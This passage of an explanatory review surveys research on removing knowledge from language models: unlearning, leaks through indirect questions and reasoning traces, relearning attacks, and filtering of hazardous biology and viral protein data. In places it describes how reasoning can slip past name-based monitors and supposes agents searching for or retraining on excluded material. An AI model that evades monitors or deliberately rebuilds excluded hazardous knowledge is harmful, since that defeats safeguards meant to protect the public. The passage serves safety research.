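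The method can only cut paths it finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, while a map of relations built from the text of the novels yielded 2,794 that the model knew. A supporting fact that nobody has identified, like "household type 2", stays in the model. The score also measures only damage to the paths, not whether the model can still infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

### Roundabout questions and written reasoning

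A model doesn't necessarily deduce everything that follows from the facts it has learned. Somebody who gets both facts about Xavier out of a model can draw the conclusion themselves, but for an epistemic exclusion it matters whether the model does so itself. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested this by asking for removed facts indirectly. If a model should have forgotten that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. They used six forms of reasoning, including chains like this one, elimination of alternatives, and rejecting a claim because one of its consequences is false.

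They measured how much of a model's original accuracy unlearning destroyed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task-vector method destroyed 59% for direct questions and 64% for chains, but only 28% for backward arguments. Gradient ascent on the same model had the opposite result, destroying 72% for direct questions and 89% for backward arguments. Across all 18 combinations of six methods and three models, simple chains revealed more than direct questions in 10, which is little better than chance. But a determined questioner can try all six forms, and in 17 of the 18 combinations at least one of them revealed more than the direct question did.

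Each of these figures is hard to interpret on its own. A multi-step question also depends on facts the model was supposed to keep and on its general ability to reason, so a wrong answer may reflect damage to either of those. In a few cases, accuracy on indirect questions rose after unlearning, by as much as 55%. The results are good evidence that direct questions are a poor test of forgetting, but weaker evidence that any particular kind of question is the best alternative.

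Models that write out their reasoning before they answer make some of this visible. Maharjan and Liu (*ShadowBench*, 2026) used three unlearning methods to remove Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B. They then described him without naming him and asked the model to pick out another fact about him, such as Neuralink when the description mentioned the Hyperloop. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly. After unlearning, the model still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly, and Musk's name appeared in about nine out of ten of its reasoning traces.

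Qwen seems to have relied partly on the person's name. When Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while reasoning, its accuracy fell to 63%, though an awkward instruction might lower accuracy by itself. With less famous people, the name never appeared in the reasoning, yet accuracy on the same kind of question stayed between 60% and 90%. Maharjan and Liu think the model links such a person's traits directly to each other. If so, a monitor that looks for the forbidden name would miss reasoning that uses those links.

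Their term "illusion of forgetting" is a little strong for this experiment. The illusion requires that the model appear to forget, and only one of the three methods clearly reduced Qwen's ability to answer direct questions about Musk. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) also warns that measurements of unlearning in reasoning models can be confounded.

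Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found leaks with different facts, the biographies of invented authors. They applied four older unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to remove the facts about a tenth of the authors. Between 77% and 90% of the model's answers about those authors still contained the facts. A newer method called R²MU, designed for reasoning models, stopped the leaks, but the model's reasoning broke down into repetition or nonsense on at least 95% of the questions about those authors.

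Maccoby and Wang's own system avoids both problems. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence, and when it detects a forbidden fact, the system cuts the text there and steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. None of the answers leaked, and performance on other questions stayed within 0.02 of the original. The system doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model still contains every forbidden fact. That may satisfy a company that controls how people use its model, but it isn't an epistemic exclusion, because the filter acts only after the model has begun to use the knowledge.

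### Facts that nobody wrote down

So far the target was a fact that the model had learned and the developers could name. A model may also infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. This is a case of out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. One of Evans's examples is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately must have worked out the year without writing it down.

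Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether deleting a dangerous fact from the training data is enough if indirect evidence of it remains. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One example might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows the location to two points, and a third distance shows which is correct. To make the city harder to locate, the researchers added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 km of it.

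A language model was trained on examples that referred to Paris only as "City 50337" and never said which city that was. After training, the model could name the city behind such a label 56% of the time, averaged across five cities, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people eat there, it gave 57% probability to the right food, against alternatives from neighbouring countries. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked much worse than training on them, so the model had probably identified the cities during training rather than when it was asked about them.

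In another task, the only evidence was a series of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities a model gave showed which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4. As with the freezer, training combines many pieces of weak evidence.

The inference was unreliable, however. The models often failed on more complicated functions, and their absolute accuracy on the coins was low. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make such inferences from the far messier evidence about a real hazard. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that compared them, and current models are much more capable than either.

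Later experiments have tested related abilities, though repeating the city test on the strongest current models would be more informative. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could then report that they were risky. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, researchers trained GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, on descriptions of three invented chatbots and then showed it samples of their replies. It could identify only Pangolin, which always answers in German, and not the chatbot that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers or the one that prefers words beginning with vowels.

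Inference from scattered evidence is harder for a designer to prevent than the inference about Camila's family. The minimum cut works on a list of facts, any of which the designer can remove. But no single distance identifies Paris, and deleting a few of the roughly 5,000 examples about it would change little. The designer would have to remove most of the distances or make the model bad at geography.

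All these experiments measure what a model can work out when asked. None tests whether it would look for the missing fact, which is the other half of Yudkowsky's definition. A test might take a model trained to forget Ginny's brothers and give it a search engine and a task where their names would help. Good's theorem suggests that a competent agent would look them up if searching were free, and these unlearning methods give it no reason not to.

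## Removing a whole subject: hazardous biology

Developers who want a model to be useless for making biological weapons need it to know little about a whole area of virology and still do everything else well. Researchers call the unwanted subject the forget domain and everything else the retain domain, and someone has to decide where the boundary between them lies. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a ban on help with bombs should cover only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry. They regard this as a policy question that no training method can settle.

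The problem is hardest for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The developer can't monitor or recall these copies. Users can also fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of data), so an exclusion has to remain effective after that training.

### Unlearning and relearning

The usual baseline for unlearning a subject is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024 along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose harmless answers stand in for hazardous knowledge. As a model reads, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, h. RMU uses a random list u and a fixed scale c, and trains the model to make ‖h − c·u‖² small on text about the forbidden subject while keeping h close to its original value on other text. The model then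 processes a passage about viruses as something close to noise.

RMU probably leaves much of the knowledge in the model, however. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7% (guessing would score 25%). After brief further training on related material, accuracy rose to 49.8%. The researchers had chosen that material to share as little information as possible with the test questions, so it is unlikely to have taught the model many of the answers. RMU had also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1% to 45.5%.

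Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to which directions in the representation unlearning changes. If the representations have variance σ² along some direction, T steps of relearning undo a share of roughly 1 − exp(−aσ²T) of the unlearning along it, for some constant a. By the time relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Older methods mostly change the high-variance directions. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found in *RepSelect* that these directions carry broad content, such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the", which explains why changing them also damages the model's other abilities.

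Both groups therefore confine the unlearning to low-variance directions, which greatly limits relearning. After unlearning with RepSelect, Llama gave correct biology answers a probability of 0.017, which rose to only 0.033 after relearning. Xiao and colleagues got their best result on computer security questions, where relearning raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. But Sondej and colleagues used only 567 short texts to specify what biology the model should forget, and 282 to test whether it came back. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can remove a whole subject and keep it out through hundreds of millions of tokens of further training.

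### Leaving out documents

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a procedure whose result matches a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Filtering the pretraining data produces that model directly.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology papers. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent such documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

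A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also had their models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method related to RMU. Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability.

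The effect of filtering also lasted much longer than that of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking soon lost its effect even when the extra training used unrelated Wikipedia articles.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers also tried replacing the missing information with false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone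 and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Leaving out tokens

A document filter keeps or drops whole pages, but a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They filtered out medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology.

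The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's biology ability less than filtering documents did.

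The gap also grew with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train that model. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

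A simple classifier reading these models' internal states could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one reading an unfiltered model's. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They seem to detect that a passage is unfamiliar but represent little of its content.

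Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels, though. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

### Storing the subject separately

Knowledge localization keeps the unwanted material in training but controls where the model stores what it learns from it. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers reserve some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only those parameters, which the developers delete before release.

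Localization could tolerate missed labels better than filtering does, because once the reserved parameters specialize in a subject, the model may also use them for unlabelled text on that subject. It also yields two models from one training run, since the developer can keep the complete version for trusted users. It in effect builds in the separate modules that Arbital's page on limited AI said a general reasoner would not have. However, other parameters may store some of the knowledge, which would then survive the deletion.

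### Viral proteins

Some models specialize in biology. Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text, and scientists use them to predict what mutations do. Developers have already filtered the training data of some biology models. For example, the training data of Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus).

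Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this safeguard by training models from scratch at five sizes, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and four exclusions, each contained in the one above it:

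| Proteins removed | Number of sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

About four fifths of the widest exclusion consists of non-viral proteins. A viral protein's non-viral relatives have similar sequences, so they provide evidence about it.

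In the main test, the model predicts one hidden amino acid in a protein from the rest. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid. A model that gives equal probability to each of the 20 standard amino acids has a loss of ln 20, or about 3 nats. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, for the correct amino acid.

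Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, which alters the typical probability of a correct prediction by less than 1%. On viral proteins, the widest exclusion raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, lowering that probability by about 15%. The narrowest exclusion removed 1/42 as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.102 nats. The effect was selective but moderate, and fell far short of eliminating the model's ability to predict viral proteins.

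Larger models lost more from filtering, because an unfiltered model gains more from its viral data as it grows. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models rank mutations by their predicted effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. A model trained without viral proteins gained only 0.071, although the two improved equally on non-viral proteins. So about a third of the improvement on viruses came from learning about other proteins. They trained each model only once, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

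For the largest model trained without viral proteins, one family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the added loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model predicted this family best, with a loss of 1.05 nats against 1.64 for the next best, which left the most room for the loss to rise. Filtering made almost no difference on mutations in the influenza family. An average over all viral proteins can therefore make the effect of an exclusion look much more even than it is.

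The researchers restored the lost ability cheaply by training the models on the excluded sequences. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, which took $47 to $79 of computing, well under 1% of what its original training used. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. It doesn't include finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, the length used in *Deep Ignorance*, would cost about $50, so resisting that many steps is weaker protection than it sounds.

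Part of the ability returned without any viral data. After the largest filtered model was trained on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

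### Suppressing the subject during training

Filtering gives a model no training signal about the subject it leaves out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds one by training the model against some of the removed documents. It filters out the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes those documents harder for it to predict.

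With about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone then needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. RMU needed 0.15 million and token filtering 0.23 million. Suppression had little effect on general text but somewhat raised the loss on biology questions.

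Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about a hundredth of a percent of the model's training data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end. Their figure for filtering alone is also far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but durability depends on the test, and the two tests were different. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of a medical article, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions about dangerous viruses. The models and filters differed too.

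### Why a subject comes out more cleanly than a fact

A filter that drops every document about Camila's family removes the supporting facts along with the target, without anyone having to list them. Facts within a subject tend to support one another more than outside facts do, so removing the whole subject eliminates many of the ways a model could infer the target.

Much of biology also can't be deduced from general principles. Someone who understands place value can work out that 333 is a multiple of 9, but knowing all about human proteins isn't enough to work out the full sequence of a viral one. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they removed only some virus families from the training data, the damage to the model's predictions stayed largely within those families. The model had needed data from each family to predict it well.

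The tests are also more lenient. They permit some loss in neighbouring biology and some remaining knowledge of the forget domain, the kind of "good enough" exclusion Yudkowsky allowed for. They report averages, which can be low even when a few important facts remain accessible.

None of these experiments tested a model that reasons at length about what it is missing. A commenter replying to O'Brien (2026) on the forum LessWrong objected that a clever model might rebuild dangerous knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry, and that only damage to its general abilities could prevent this. The protein results give the objection some support, since part of the models' knowledge of viruses came from other proteins, but the models tested so far are too small to settle the question.

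### Agents that can look things up

An agent with a search engine can find the missing documents, and the tests with supplied abstracts suggest that it could use them. Filtering, like unlearning, gives the agent no reason to stay ignorant, and an agent that could retrain itself might fill the gap permanently. The excluded findings are hard to deduce because they come from experiments, but an agent with a laboratory could repeat those experiments.

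In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of search because people can use a search engine without an AI. By fall 2026, O'Brien had changed his mind. He wrote that he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, even though he knows how to code. He now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the 2025 paper "painted a too rosy picture". He thinks a robust method would prevent a model both from learning the subject and from reasoning about it when somebody supplies the material, but nobody has such a method.

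The same weakness is useful to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers. The developer could give trusted biologists access to a database of the excluded material while everyone else uses the model without it. Rathi and Radford add that a monitor has more to detect when a model has to work out a missing subject in its written reasoning.

### The censor's use of the same tools

A method that removes virology from training data can also remove the record of a massacre. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, and they rate data filtering as the deepest of these. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* also starts with a keyword list. Censorship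 can also affect the models of developers who have no wish to censor. Western models give more censored answers in Simplified Chinese because the public text they learn from has already been censored.

Filtering is hard to use for censorship because the censor must control the whole training process. A government can more easily ban a model or order its provider to block certain answers. The case for filtering is also strongest for open models, which other safeguards protect least. Nobody can recall an open model, as the University of Oxford noted when announcing the results of *Deep Ignorance*, and anyone with a copy can strip out its filters and refusals. If filtering a narrow part of biology does almost no harm to the model's other abilities and makes misuse even moderately harder, it seems worth doing.

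Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they also call for competing models, better tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of training methods, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure is especially important for filtering, because a refusal shows users that a subject is off limits, while a model that never learned the subject just answers badly. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.
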